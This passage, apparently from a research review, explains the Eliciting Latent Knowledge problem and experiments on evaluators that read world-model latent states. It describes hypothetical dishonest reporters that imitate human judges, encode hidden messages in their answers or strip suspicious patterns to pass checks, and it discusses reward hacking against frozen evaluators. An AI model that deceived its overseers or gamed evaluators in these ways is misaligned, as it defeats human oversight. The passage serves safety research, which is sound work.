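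The two reporters give identical answers throughout training and fit the data perfectly, because the training cases are exactly those in which people can tell what happened. If people sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator fits better, because it can reproduce the mistakes and the direct translator can't. Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce this problem, such as training an AI critic to point out how a person's answer might be wrong. They also note that if 10,000 examples are enough to learn the direct translator, training can tolerate an error rate well below 1 in 10,000. But they treat errors as a secondary issue, since training might find the human simulator even with perfect answers.

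"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" treats the problem as a game in which a "builder" proposes a training strategy and a "breaker" describes a possible world where it fails. The breaker wins by showing that the reporter would give a clearly wrong answer to a straightforward question, even though the predictor's state reflects the right one. The breaker's world only has to be possible, so a strategy that would work in 99 cases out of 100 still loses.

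Christiano and colleagues chose this standard because they fear that methods that work on human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, with little warning. It also lets them reject an idea on paper faster than they could by experiment. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that the standard has a serious drawback, in that researchers who use it can miss strategies that would work because of the structure of realistic models.

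### Better data

One way to separate the two reporters is to collect cases that fool people. Suppose one person operates the vault and tries to deceive another, who watches the footage. The operator then supplies the training answers. There may be a hundred ways to hack the camera. The operator thinks of methods 7, 9 and 42 and uses method 9. The observer checks for methods 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer will make errors in training.

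However, a reporter that imitates an ideal observer, who checks all hundred, will not, though it will still miss an attack that relies on physics nobody understands. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but Christiano and colleagues argue that gradient descent may produce some knowledge with less compute than any process that people can follow. They compare a future version of AlphaFold, an AI that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that could also explain why each protein folds as it does. The second might take far more compute to train. If so, a reporter that imitates people who are as well informed as the training budget allows would still pass every test.

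### Penalties on the human simulator

If better data can't separate the two reporters, a penalty on the reporter's complexity might still lead training to favour the direct translator. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how a person thinks, while a direct translator for one question needs only a few definitions.

The counterexample is a very large predictor. The complexity of the human simulator depends only on the person's model, but the direct translator gets more complex as the predictor's variables get further from the person's. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The predictor tracks every cell, while the people see only total counts for large blocks and think in terms of moving objects. To recognize an object, the direct translator must store its whole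 pattern of cells. Suppose the people's model takes 10,000 numbers to write down and there are five kinds of object. If each object has 100 cells, the translator needs about 500 numbers and is simpler than the human simulator. If each has 10,000 cells, the translator needs about 50,000 numbers and is more complex.

Penalizing computation time looks more promising. The predictor has already computed what is happening, so the direct translator can reuse the result, while the human simulator has to reproduce a person's reasoning from scratch. But in a predictor with ten trillion variables, even looking up an answer could be slow, and the training questions may not require much human reasoning. Christiano and colleagues consider this counterexample weaker than the earlier ones. A dataset with hard enough questions might give the direct translator a lasting advantage, although they don't know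 how to build one.

Another penalty uses the order in which the predictor computes its results. If it simulates events in sequence, it determines what happened to the diamond before it determines what the camera will show. Training could therefore penalize reporters that rely on late results. The counterexample is a robber who first rigs the camera so that it will always show a diamond, and then decides whether to steal the real one. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, even though the robber may still steal it. A reporter can avoid relying on later results by stopping at that point and answering "yes".

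The two reporters also produce different patterns across many cases. Suppose the vault's actions have an innocent-looking feature that helps to corrupt the camera. When this feature is present, the predictor assigns a 49% probability to tampering and an independent 1% probability to a successful defence of the diamond. People don't understand the feature, so they would assign 1% to each. Either event makes the diamond look safe, so the predicted footage shows a diamond about half the time.

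| | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Reports tampering | 49% | about 25% |
| Reports that the diamond is safe | 1% | about 25% |
| Reports both | 0.5% | about 0.25% |
| Both, if the two reports were independent | 0.5% | about 6% |

Whenever the footage shows a diamond, the human simulator treats the two explanations as equally likely and almost never reports both. Christiano and colleagues put its rate of reporting both at 0.5%, but that is the rate among cases where the diamond looks safe. People who compared many answers might notice that the two explanations exclude each other for no good reason, and training could penalize such patterns. A dishonest reporter could still pass by finding and removing suspicious patterns in its answers. This would take extra computation, perhaps more than honest translation, but Christiano and colleagues call this argument far from watertight.

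### The prize proposals

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited proposals in January and February 2022. Its *ELK prize results* reports 197 entries, of which 32 won prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 received honourable mentions of $1,000. A proposal won a prize if it got past every counterexample ARC had already listed.

A popular idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary with the latent state even when the footage is identical. If the diamond is safe in one situation and stolen in another, but the footage is the same, the human simulator gives the same answer in both, while the direct translator gives different answers.

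The counterexample is a reporter that uses the latent state as a random seed (a source of arbitrary digits). Suppose people who saw certain footage would think a theft was 5% likely, and 5% of such cases are thefts. The reporter scrambles the latent state into a number between 0 and 1, and answers "stolen" if the number is below 0.05. Two randomly chosen cases with this footage then get different answers 9.5% of the time (2 × 0.05 × 0.95), the same rate as with the direct translator. But the reporter identifies only 5% of the thefts. It also makes no errors in training, where people are certain of the answers and the random number has no effect.

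Other entrants proposed rewarding answers that are useful to a second AI, for example one that has to guess the predictor's internal state. Random answers would be much less useful. But a reporter could hide information in the wording of its answers. Limiting the reporter to short, consistent answers would help, but it could still encode messages in details that the footage doesn't settle, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon or, sometimes, whether someone has tampered with the camera.

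The remaining prizewinners took several other approaches:

| Proposal | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| Require answers to change gradually when the latent state does. If a thief puts up a screen with a fake picture a little faster each time, the answer shouldn't flip once the screen is too fast for the camera to catch. | The latent state might consist of something like sentences, where adding "not" is a small change that reverses the meaning. |
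| Compress the latent state until it can still answer many questions but can't reproduce the footage. | The most compact summary might be a list of what people would conclude. |
| Train reporters for a series of gradually stronger predictors, and change each reporter as little as possible. | A predictor might start to represent the world in a new way, and adding a human simulator for the new part might be the smallest change. |
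| Make the smallest edit to the latent state that changes one answer, rerun the predictor, and check whether the other answers still make sense. | The reporter might treat edits to one small part of the state as coded instructions about which scenario to describe. |

These counterexamples vary in strength. The Alignment Research Center says it is unclear whether the compression counterexample is computationally feasible, and that the proposal it targets does seem to make dishonesty harder. The proposal to use a series of predictors resembles a common hope among machine-learning researchers that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest because small updates are enough to preserve its honesty. Its counterexample shows that this could fail if the predictor's representation changes abruptly, but not that abrupt changes are common.

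### Using honest answers to score plans

An honest reporter would make it possible to build a better evaluator. For each plan, the predictor would compute a latent state, the reporter would answer questions about it, and people would score the plan using both the answers and the footage. They could then train a reward model to imitate their scores. In the vault, they would reject any plan for which the reporter's answers indicated that the footage was misleading. A human simulator would be useless because its answers would be wrong whenever a plan fooled people, so the planner would still benefit from tampering.

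It's harder to score plans with long-term consequences. Christiano and colleagues don't expect the reporter to answer "How good is this future?", because it isn't a plain factual question. They suggest that people judge only the near future and delegate the rest. Someone compares the versions of themselves that might exist tomorrow under different plans. For example, they will probably prefer a version that has eaten to one that has missed a meal. The version they choose then picks among the versions that might exist the following day, and so on through a long chain. A plan's score is the predicted opinion of the last person in the chain.

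The planner can do well without predicting that opinion in detail, by keeping people safe and preserving their options until they work out what they want. But the people who judge a future must not be the ones living in it, or the planner could get high scores by making them easy to please.

Even then, honest answers to plain questions would not expose every kind of manipulation. In one example, someone watches a carefully designed ten-second advertisement and decides five years later to devote their life to making paperclips, though nothing looks wrong at any point. Christiano and colleagues would compare this future with others that looked equally good beforehand, in which the person saw different advertisements, and distrust a conclusion the person reached in only one of them. They admit that making this precise would be complicated. Their plan for building a good evaluator from honest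 answers therefore depends on several unsolved problems besides ELK.

### Whether the labels contain enough information

Some critics doubt that a guaranteed solution is possible, because it would need information that its training data don't contain. Suppose an algorithm produced reporters that were guaranteed never to answer "yes" when the truth is "no", and to answer "yes" correctly in at least one case that people couldn't label. Someone could add the new cases to the training data and run the algorithm again. If this could continue until no such cases remained, the final reporter would answer every question correctly.

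This seems too good to be true, because some questions depend on what people value. Suppose a surgical plan would turn a pet dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog would look healthy, but it would starve because its body couldn't use any food on Earth. Doing the same to a diamond would make no difference to its owner. To extend "healthy" and "diamond" to such cases, an algorithm apparently has to know what people want from dogs and diamonds, but its training data contain only answers to factual questions. The algorithm could refuse to answer in strange cases, but it would have to recognize that mirror-imaging a dog is strange in a way that matters and rotating it is not, which seems to require the same knowledge.

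One good reply to this argument is that ELK in its narrow form covers only questions with clear answers, and a reporter can label a case as ambiguous. A planner can then look for plans under which the diamond is unambiguously safe, without settling what counts as a diamond in every situation. Another is that the repeated runs may not cover everything. If the first run adds a quarter of all cases, the next an eighth, and so on, together they will never add more than half. Finally, an ordinary learned reporter would not be guaranteed to be free of errors, and any mistakes it made would enter the training data for later runs.

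The objection is therefore much stronger against a reporter that must extend concepts without limit than against the narrow version. But the dog example is still troubling, because someone who had never heard of mirror-image molecules would think "Is the dog healthy?" had a clear answer. Asking "Will the dog be able to eat?" would reveal the problem, but someone would have to think of that question first.

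### Whether a faithful translation is the right one

A reporter could also describe the latent state accurately while giving words the wrong meanings. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, a standard formal language, has an interpretation that makes them all true. The teacher's answers are a set of sentences, and a large latent state contains a vast number of things their words could refer to. Training rewards any interpretation that makes the answers true, even if it links "diamond" to something unrelated.

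A rough calculation shows how easily this could happen. Suppose the latent state has a million on-off units that behave like independent coin flips. A particular unit has a 1 in 2^20 chance, or about one in a million, of matching 20 yes-or-no answers, so on average about one unit will match all 20 by accident. If a dictionary can instead be based on whether two units are equal, there are about 500 billion pairs to choose from, and it takes about 39 answers to bring the expected number of accidental matches below one.

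By the same calculation, each additional answer halves the number of accidental matches, so a large dataset should eliminate most of them. Penalties on complexity would also help. But no amount of correct data from easy cases will eliminate the human simulator, which interprets "the diamond is in the vault" as "people would conclude that the diamond is in the vault".

One proposed remedy is to train the reporter on the judgments of experts who have analyzed the predictor's internals and traced how its features developed during training. The reporter's answers would then have to fit the network's structure as well as the teacher's answers. Christiano and colleagues see this as closely related to their own approach. When a human concept corresponds to a very complicated function of the network's internals, experts also need a rule for choosing among interpretations. If they could state that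 rule fully, researchers could use it to train reporters directly.

### What happened after 2021

In 2021, Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the report, gave a 50% chance that a worst-case solution to ELK was possible and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) soon moved towards a different method, described in its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). Researchers would find an explanation of why the predicted footage shows a diamond in trusted cases, then check whether the same explanation applies to a new plan. It would not apply if the footage showed a diamond because of a hacked camera, so an evaluator could reject the plan without finding "diamond" in the latent state.

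This method assumes that some feasible procedure can tell normal explanations from abnormal ones. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* examines that assumption for planners that choose actions by their predicted outcomes. According to the center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account of the agenda in 2026, nobody has yet turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and work on it is mostly on hold.

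ARC now concentrates on estimating a network's behaviour from its weights instead of from test runs, which are poor at finding rare failures. If a network fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have a 99.9% chance of missing the failure. ARC has a method that estimates the average output of a simple type of network over random inputs, and for typical weights it is more efficient than running the network on samples. The long-term plan is to estimate the probability of a catastrophe and train the network until the estimate is very low. The plan requires a mathematically defined function that scores the network's outputs or the resulting states of the world. The researcher calls this the most neglected part of the agenda, so ARC still lacks an evaluator.

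People who have worked at ARC disagree about its prospects. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a series of posts, a former ARC researcher explains why they became sceptical. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's returning executive director calls the search for mechanistic explanations an ambitious bet but is excited about its chances.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) contains the clearest theoretical advance, a proof about methods that rely on feedback. It represents the environment as a graph of how its variables, the agent's decisions and the rewards affect one another. Rewards can depend only on variables that the developers observe. In one example, an AI answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Nobody measures sunshine, so no reward can depend directly on whether the sun was shining.

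Friedl and colleagues call an agent "robustly capable" if it acts optimally after any change in the environment's probabilities. They prove that a training strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may produce one that simulates the evaluation process instead of an honest one, even if all the feedback during training is correct. Therefore, no strategy that relies only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent. Training on a wider range of situations would not necessarily make dishonest agents fail, since an agent can be competent in all of them and still report what the evaluators would accept.

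The proof concerns certainty, so it doesn't rule out a strategy that nearly always produces honest agents. It also doesn't cover methods that use a network's internal workings, such as the penalties on complexity and computation time. The evidence against these methods is ARC's list of counterexamples, which is incomplete. Christiano and colleagues were most hopeful about ideas for which they had no clear counterexample, such as examining why a reporter's answers are consistent, but these ideas were also less concrete. Methods with counterexamples might still work well on the networks people actually train.

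Christiano and colleagues use this possibility in their practical advice. If they had to act immediately, they would train many reporters with different data and penalties, and treat a plan as suspect if any of them reported tampering. If each of ten reporters had an independent 30% chance of being a direct translator, there would be a 97% chance that at least one was. But the chances may not be independent. Whatever favours the human simulator in one training run may favour it in all of them, in which case ten reporters could be little better than one. The worst-case argument doesn't show which case is closer to the truth, because it doesn't estimate how often training produces a human simulator.

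## Experiments on agents that score their own latent states

Many working agents contain evaluators that read a learned latent state, so they offer some evidence about what training produces in practice. Engineers usually train the reward model and critic directly on the planner's latent state, so that nobody has to translate between two codes. Such an evaluator can still learn to score the wrong part of that state, as in the vault example. Another difficulty is that during planning it scores latent states predicted by the world model, and those predictions may be wrong.

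### What shapes the latent state

Dreamer's latent state has two parts. A recurrent state h_t summarizes the past, and a code z_t adds information from the current input x_t. An encoder produces z_t when there is an input. An imagined rollout has no inputs, so a dynamics predictor estimates z_t from h_t. Both parts feed into the reward model, a decoder that reconstructs x_t, and a small network that predicts whether the episode will continue (c_t).

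Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, train all of these together with the loss

L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 L_rep.

The first term is L_pred = −ln p(x_t | h_t, z_t) − ln p(r_t | h_t, z_t) − ln p(c_t | h_t, z_t). It is small when the latent state gives a high probability to the actual input, reward and continuation. The other two terms, L_dyn and L_rep, measure the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the encoder's distribution over z_t and the dynamics predictor's. L_dyn trains the predictor to match the encoder, and L_rep trains the encoder to produce codes that are easier to predict. The codes could become trivially easy to predict if the encoder discarded the input, so each of these two terms stops affecting training once it falls below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits).

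The critic learns mainly from imagined rollouts of 16 steps. Its target for each imagined state is the predicted reward plus a discounted mix of two values for the next state, the critic's estimate and the target. With Dreamer's discount of γ = 0.997, the first 16 steps of a constant reward account for only about 5% of its total value, so the critic has to estimate the other 95%. It also learns from recorded trajectories with their real rewards, at 0.3 times the weight, which should limit the harm from a poor reward model.

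Reward has more influence on the latent state in some other agents. MuZero, which DeepMind published in 2020, learned Go, chess, shogi and Atari games without a decoder. Its latent state only has to predict rewards, values and the moves that a search would favour. TD-MPC2, a 2024 agent for controlling simulated robots, has no decoder either, but its predicted latent state must also match the encoding of the next real observation. By contrast, LeWorldModel, a 2026 world model, learns from video and actions without any reward.

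| Model | Reconstructs the input | Matches the next encoded state | Predicts reward | Predicts value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | yes | yes | yes | no (the critic trains separately) |
| MuZero | no | no | yes | yes |
| TD-MPC2 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| LeWorldModel | no | yes | no | no |

The idea that supports MuZero's approach is value equivalence, which Christopher Grimm and colleagues formalized in 2020. Take a set of policies π and a set of functions v that assign values to states. A model is value equivalent to the environment if, for every π and v in these sets and every state s,

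E_model[r + γ v(s′) | s, π] = E_env[r + γ v(s′) | s, π],

where s′ is the next state. Such a model can be wrong about anything that never affects these sums. This is an attractive way to use limited capacity, because the model need not represent background pixels.

In the vault example, if the training reward is 1 whenever the camera shows a diamond, a model that tracks only the picture can satisfy the equation perfectly. An evaluator attached to that model later can't recover the diamond's location, because the latent state no longer contains it. If the reward came from inspecting the diamond itself, the same method would keep the information the evaluator needs. Value equivalence therefore makes the latent state about as good as the reward used to train it, which is little help when designers are unsure of the reward.

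LeCun's 2022 design trains the world model without reward and adds the evaluator afterwards. The cost of a state s is C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s), where IC is the hard-wired intrinsic cost and TC is the trainable critic. Models in the same tradition, including LeWorldModel, often use a simpler fixed cost. They encode an image of the goal as z_g and score a plan by the squared distance ‖ẑ − z_g‖², where ẑ is the plan's predicted final latent state. This needs no reward data or hand-written definition of success, but it relies on distances between latent states reflecting the differences people care about.

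### How latent error becomes reward error

Let ẑ_k be the latent state that the world model predicts k steps ahead, and let z_k be the encoding of what would really happen. The latent error is e_k = ‖ẑ_k − z_k‖. Suppose the reward model r̂ has slope S, meaning that its output changes by at most S for each unit of change in the latent state. Suppose also that on real encoded states it is within ε_R of the correct reward r_k. Then

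|r̂(ẑ_k) − r_k| ≤ |r̂(ẑ_k) − r̂(z_k)| + |r̂(z_k) − r_k| ≤ S·e_k + ε_R.

The latent error grows because each prediction starts from the last one. If the world model adds a new error of at most ε at each step and multiplies the existing error by at most A, then e_{k+1} ≤ A·e_k + ε. With A = 1 and a correct starting state, e_k can reach kε. Over a rollout of H steps, the total error in the undiscounted reward is at most

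S·ε·H(H + 1)/2 + H·ε_R.

If S = 1, ε = 0.01, ε_R = 0.01 and H = 15, drift in the latent state can contribute up to 0.01 × 120 = 1.2 to the total error, and the reward model up to 15 × 0.01 = 0.15. A perfect reward model would therefore remove only 0.15 of the possible 1.35. The drift term would rise to about 2.0 if each step magnified existing errors by 10% (A = 1.1), and fall to about 0.79 if each step shrank them by 10% (A = 0.9).

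*Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) proves a bound of this form for worlds made of linked agents, tools and tasks. Its bound on how much worse the chosen plan can be than the best one includes a factor of 2, because the planner may overrate the plan it chooses and underrate the best one. In the example, the chosen plan could be up to 2.7 worse.

Bounds like this can be very loose. Song and Cai estimated an amplification factor of 224.9 for a network in which every node is linked to every other, by far the highest of the seven types they tried. But that network had the lowest median error of the seven after 32 steps, and none of its three runs diverged. All three runs diverged for another type of network with a factor of only 24.3. The derivation therefore explains where reward error can come from better than it predicts how large the error will be.

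It also assumes that ε_R covers every state the planner can reach, but tests usually cover typical ones. In the vault example, the evaluator that scores the diamond and the one that scores the picture both have a slope of exactly 1 and no training error, so neither number shows which evaluator will misjudge a theft in which the picture is faked.

A critic at the end of the rollout adds an error of up to its slope times the final latent error. Its slope can be much larger than the reward model's because it estimates the sum of many future rewards. With a slope of 10, the latent error of 0.15 at step 15 would change the critic's score by up to 1.5, which is more than the drift term for all 15 reward predictions combined.

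### Reward error and return in TD-MPC2

In two papers from July and August 2026, Donna Vakalis measured how well five released TD-MPC2 models predict reward, which would be a good way to check a world model if reward were all that mattered. The task was cheetah-run, in which a simulated two-legged animal earns reward for running fast.

In the July paper, *Operator-on-F complements value-equivalence*, Vakalis (2026) ran each model forward five steps under recorded actions and compared the result with the encoding of the state the simulator reached. Vakalis calls the difference "operator error" and divides each quantity's error by that quantity's normal spread, so an error of 1 is as large as the typical variation.

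| Parameters | Return | Operator error | Reward-prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 13.3 | 0.91 | 0.042 |
| 5 million | 26.1 | 0.30 | 0.028 |
| 19 million | 91.5 | 0.28 | 0.053 |
| 48 million | 43.9 | 0.36 | 0.031 |
| 317 million | 0.9 | 2.62 | 0.091 |

Return falls as operator error grows, with a rank correlation of −0.90 (−1 would mean exactly opposite orderings). Reward-prediction error stays between 0.028 and 0.091, and its rank correlation with return is only −0.30. Vakalis (2026) concludes in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* that a world model can be badly wrong even when its reward error is small.

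The August paper describes the largest model's reward error as among the best of the five, while the July paper says it is the highest. The July paper's table supports its description, since the model's error of 0.091 is more than three times the lowest value. A check of reward error would have correctly ranked this model last, although 0.091 looks harmless on its own.

An appendix to the July paper weakens the main conclusion further. Vakalis also compared the reward model's output on the predicted latent state with its output on the real encoded one, and divided the difference by the normal spread. This normalized difference, which measures the drift term in the derivation, correlates with return at −0.90, as strongly as operator error does. Adding the value output brings the correlation to −1.00. The July paper attributes the advantage of operator error in this comparison mostly to normalization.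 An error of 0.09 is small if rewards range from 0 to 1 but large if they hardly vary, so the evaluator's outputs did reveal the failure once they were normalized.

The August paper says operator error covers "task variables", which is also a generous description for this comparison. Under the July definition, operator error covers the model's own reward and value outputs and the 16 directions in which its encoded states vary most. None of these has to be a physical quantity such as speed.

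With only five models, a rank correlation at least this strong in either direction would occur by chance about 8% of the time if the two orderings were unrelated. The reported 95% interval, from −0.90 to −0.70, comes from resampling test situations within the same five models, so it doesn't account for how few models there are. The five models also share one training recipe. The collapse of the 317-million-parameter model is specific to cheetah-run. On two other tasks, the same model has low operator error and earns returns of about 800 to 930. Across several tasks and model sizes together, the association between operator error and return weakens to −0.49.

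Vakalis also asked whether training on reward at least makes a model more accurate about what matters for the task. On physical observations from cheetah-run, three LeWorldModel runs trained without reward had an average operator error of 0.384, about 0.46 times the error of the TD-MPC2 model trained on that task (0.840). The gap remained with a non-linear readout (a ratio of 0.495) and grew slightly when the comparison included only the seven quantities that readouts could recover well from both models (0.395).

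This is evidence that reward training doesn't guarantee accurate dynamics, but it doesn't show that reward training causes the inaccuracy. The two models take different kinds of input, and there was only one reward-trained run for each version of TD-MPC2. LeWorldModel also predicts the five-step jump in one pass, while TD-MPC2 makes five predictions in a row, each of which can add error.

### Representing speed and predicting what changes it

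A latent state may contain the quantity an evaluator needs even though the world model mispredicts how actions change that quantity. The August paper tests for this in stages. First, a readout must recover the quantity from real encoded states. Next, when the action is changed, the same readout must detect the effect in the encoded state that actually results. If both checks succeed, Vakalis applies the readout to the model's predicted state and compares the predicted effect with the real one.

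The main test used three LeWorldModel runs on the cheetah task, with 96 groups of test situations per run. The quantity was torso speed after five steps. The scores below are R² values, where 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than predicting no effect, and negative scores are worse.

| Task and model | Speed read from the current state | Effect read from the real outcome | Effect read from the predicted outcome |
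|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, LeWorldModel (3 runs) | 0.58 to 0.61 | 0.13 to 0.20 | −6.33 to −3.36 |
| Cheetah, PreJEPA (5 runs) | passed | about 0.39 | −0.005 to 0.064 |
| Finger Spin, LeWorldModel (3 runs) | 0.54 to 0.56 | 0.73 to 0.79 | −0.87, 0.29 and 0.37 |

LeWorldModel's latent states contained torso speed, but its predictions of how actions would change that speed were much worse than predicting no change. The predicted change in the latent state as a whole pointed in roughly the right direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.89 to the real change (1 would mean the same direction). The part of the predicted change that the speed readout uses was nearly unrelated to the real effect and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large. A reward model that depended on speed would have ranked plans badly, and a general check of latent predictions would have missed the problem, because a readout can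 depend on a direction that makes up very little of the total change.

The severe failure did not replicate in PreJEPA, a model that predicts the features of a frozen, pretrained vision network. None of its five runs did significantly worse than predicting no effect. But all five scored close to zero, so their predictions contained almost no useful information about how actions would change speed. An evaluator using them would give nearly the same speed to every plan. On Finger Spin, in which a simulated finger spins an object, one LeWorldModel run failed severely and two were partly right. All 11 runs did worse than the same readout applied to real outcomes, so the evidence is stronger for a general gap than for severe failure.

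The extreme result also depends on a weak readout. On the cheetah task, the readout explained only 13% to 20% of the effect even when given the real outcome. When Vakalis tested LeWorldModel and PreJEPA on the same situations, LeWorldModel's readout no longer detected the real effects well enough under normal task behaviour to confirm the severe failure there. The tests cover two tasks, one quantity in each, and five steps.

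A related test on Dreamer examined which part of the latent state an evaluator should read. The encoder produces a probability distribution over codes and then samples one. A readout recovered the task quantities from the distribution at all four training checkpoints, but at none of them from the sampled code, the recurrent state h_t, or the two combined. Dreamer's reward model and critic take the combination as input. These networks are more flexible than the readout and may extract information it couldn't, but the result suggests that sampling makes rewards and values harder for them to predict.

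### Prediction error and task success

An agent can also succeed with a poor world model. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) trained Dreamer, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel on three simple control tasks, with four runs for each condition. They measured the share of variation in real encoded states that each model's imagined rollouts predicted. In one task, CartPole, the agent must swing up a pole attached to a cart and keep it balanced. One version of TD-MPC2 received a single camera frame plus the true velocities. After 30 steps, its rollouts predicted only 5% of the variation, but the agent earned a reward of 865. LeWorldModel with the same inputs predicted 94.4% of the variation but earned a reward of 195.

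One explanation is that TD-MPC2's evaluators and policy make up for its poor predictions. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed its reward, value and policy networks and planned with the frozen latent dynamics alone. Versions with accurate rollouts did about as well as before, while the camera-based versions with inaccurate rollouts did much worse on Pendulum and CartPole. A critic that scores the current, real latent state can guide an agent well even if long predictions are useless, especially if the agent replans after every step. Across 30 tasks, a multi-task TD-MPC2 model showed no significant relation between reward and rollout accuracy (rank correlation −0.11).

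This is good news for agents that act on familiar tasks and get frequent feedback, but less so for anyone who wants to swap in a new evaluator, because much of the agent's competence may be in the old one. If it is, task success is weak evidence that the latent dynamics would support a different goal.

The same study shows that the form of the information matters a lot, even when none of it is lost. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider passed CartPole's true state through layers of reversible scrambling before LeWorldModel received it. LeWorldModel solved the task with no scrambling or one layer, but failed with two or three. Camera images also present the state in a form that is hard to use, and velocity was the hardest part of the state to recover from them. Decoding errors were 3% to 22% for velocities, compared with 0% to 7% for positions in most conditions.

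For choosing between plans, the total prediction error can also be the wrong quantity to minimize. Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, started from identical situations and compared 300 candidate plans in each. They split the error in the predicted final states into a part common to all plans and a part that differs between them:

mean ‖p_j − z_j‖² = ‖p̄ − z̄‖² + mean ‖(p_j − p̄) − (z_j − z̄)‖².

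Here p_j and z_j are the predicted and real final latent states for plan j, and p̄ and z̄ are their averages. The common part of the error was larger in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. But in six of those 14, correcting only the differences between plans improved the choice of plan more than correcting only the common part, even though it left more total error.

Reward error works similarly. If drift adds 1.2 to every plan's score, the planner still picks the best plan. But if two plans truly differ by 0.15 and errors of 0.1 push their scores in opposite directions, it can pick the wrong one. With a distance-to-goal score, even a shared error can change the planner's choice, because moving every predicted state by the same amount can change which one is closest to the goal. In a separate experiment that executed the chosen plans, Min and colleagues found that correcting the shared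 part of the error helped LeWorldModel more on two tasks.

The experiments also separate prediction errors from evaluator errors by scoring the real final states with the same distance-to-goal cost. On Reacher, where an arm must reach a target, this raised the rank correlation between LeWorldModel's scores and the true physical error from 0.464 to 0.975. On PushT, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into place, it rose from 0.193 to 0.631. The evaluator was fairly good on these two tasks, and prediction was the main obstacle. On Cube, which involves moving a block, the scores were uninformative for all five types of model, even with real outcomes. The distance between latent states did not measure progress towards the goal on this task, so better predictions would not have made the scores informative.

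A model can have low prediction error even when its latent states are useless. When Min and colleagues removed the part of LeWorldModel's training that keeps its latent states spread out, the states collapsed into a small region. Prediction error fell by a factor of about 10,000, but success fell on every task.

Failures can come from the search as well. Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, kept three world models and their scoring functions fixed and changed only how the planner sampled plans. The models took actions as input in blocks of five, but the standard planner varied each action independently, so the variations tended to cancel within a block. Sampling one action per block and repeating it throughout the block cut the failures from 135 to 61 in 1,188 episodes. At least 55% of the 135 failures therefore came from the search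 (38% at the lower end of the confidence range).

Changing the search method can also lead a planner to places where the world model is wrong. With another planner on Push-T, holding actions in this way reduced success. Yin and colleagues traced the drop to plans that left the range of the training data. With this planner, 35.4% of the five-step movements left that range, compared with 0.7% with the standard type of planner. An evaluator that works well with one planner may fail with another that searches less familiar parts of the latent space.

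Disagreement among separately trained models is a common warning sign for such cases. In Vakalis's August paper, disagreement among the five PreJEPA runs tracked prediction error well when the actions resembled normal task behaviour (a rank correlation of 0.678), but hardly at all when the actions were random (0.027). Vakalis also cites Julia Berger and colleagues, who found that disagreement can fall while physical error rises, and that imagined rollouts can overestimate reward.

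### Readouts on a frozen world model

Robotics researchers have had some success by freezing the world model and training a small evaluator on its latent states. In *DiWA*, Chandra, Nematollahi and colleagues (2025) trained a world model on six hours of a person moving a simulated robot arm without a set task. They trained a success classifier for each skill on 50 demonstrations, using the frames that showed success as positive examples. The classifier takes a latent state and returns a probability of success, which serves as the reward in imagined rollouts. Training on this reward improved separate policies for eight simulated tasks without new interaction with the environment.

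*Dream to Remember* (Tharwat, Nematollahi and colleagues, 2026) reused these classifiers, keeping both them and the world model frozen. Each classifier consists of two small networks that take a latent state of 2,048 numbers as input. A robot policy trained on eight simulated tasks one after another, entirely inside the world model, and its average success rate rose from 63.7% to 74.8%. On a real robot arm, with its own world model and classifiers, the average success rate on three tasks ended 30 percentage points above the original policy's. The real-robot results are based on actual successes, so the gains were not just an artefact of the classifiers' scores.

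These results are probably the best evidence here that a separately trained readout can guide a planner. But the tasks are simple ones, like opening a drawer or turning on a light, where demonstrations clearly show success. People demonstrating a skill are unlikely to supply many failures that look like successes, so the data may fit a readout of apparent success as well as a readout of real success, as in the vault example.

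Tharwat and colleagues also had to penalize the policy for choosing actions far from those of the original policy. When they made this penalty ten times weaker on one task, the policy performed poorly in the actual environment. They attribute this to shortcut learning, flaws in the world model or reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task), but don't separate these causes. Freezing the evaluator didn't stop the policy from learning to exploit the system. The penalty also limits how far the policy can improve on the original.

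A frozen world model also can't learn about new situations. Tharwat and colleagues tested a different pretrained model on unfamiliar household tasks by training policies on the model's imagined versions of real demonstrations. These policies succeeded 19.6% of the time, compared with 74.9% for policies trained on the real demonstrations. Tharwat and colleagues did not train a policy by reinforcement learning inside that model, where a good success classifier would have been of little use.

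### Evaluators that go stale

If the encoder instead keeps learning, the meaning of the latent state can change after the evaluator has been trained on it. Dreamer avoids part of this problem by training its reward model, critic and encoder at the same time. An evaluator trained once on human judgments isn't updated this way. None of the 2025 and 2026 studies above measures what happens to such an evaluator as the encoder changes, because they froze the world model, audited fixed checkpoints or trained everything together. How quickly evaluators become outdated in practice is therefore unknown, but the vault example shows how it could happen unnoticed.

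Suppose the evaluator has the correct weights, V = 0.707·z1 + 0.707·z2, and gives a theft with a faked picture a score of 0. As training continues, the encoder multiplies z2 by a factor s, and the dynamics and decoder adjust so that every prediction stays the same. The theft's score becomes 0.5 − 0.5s.

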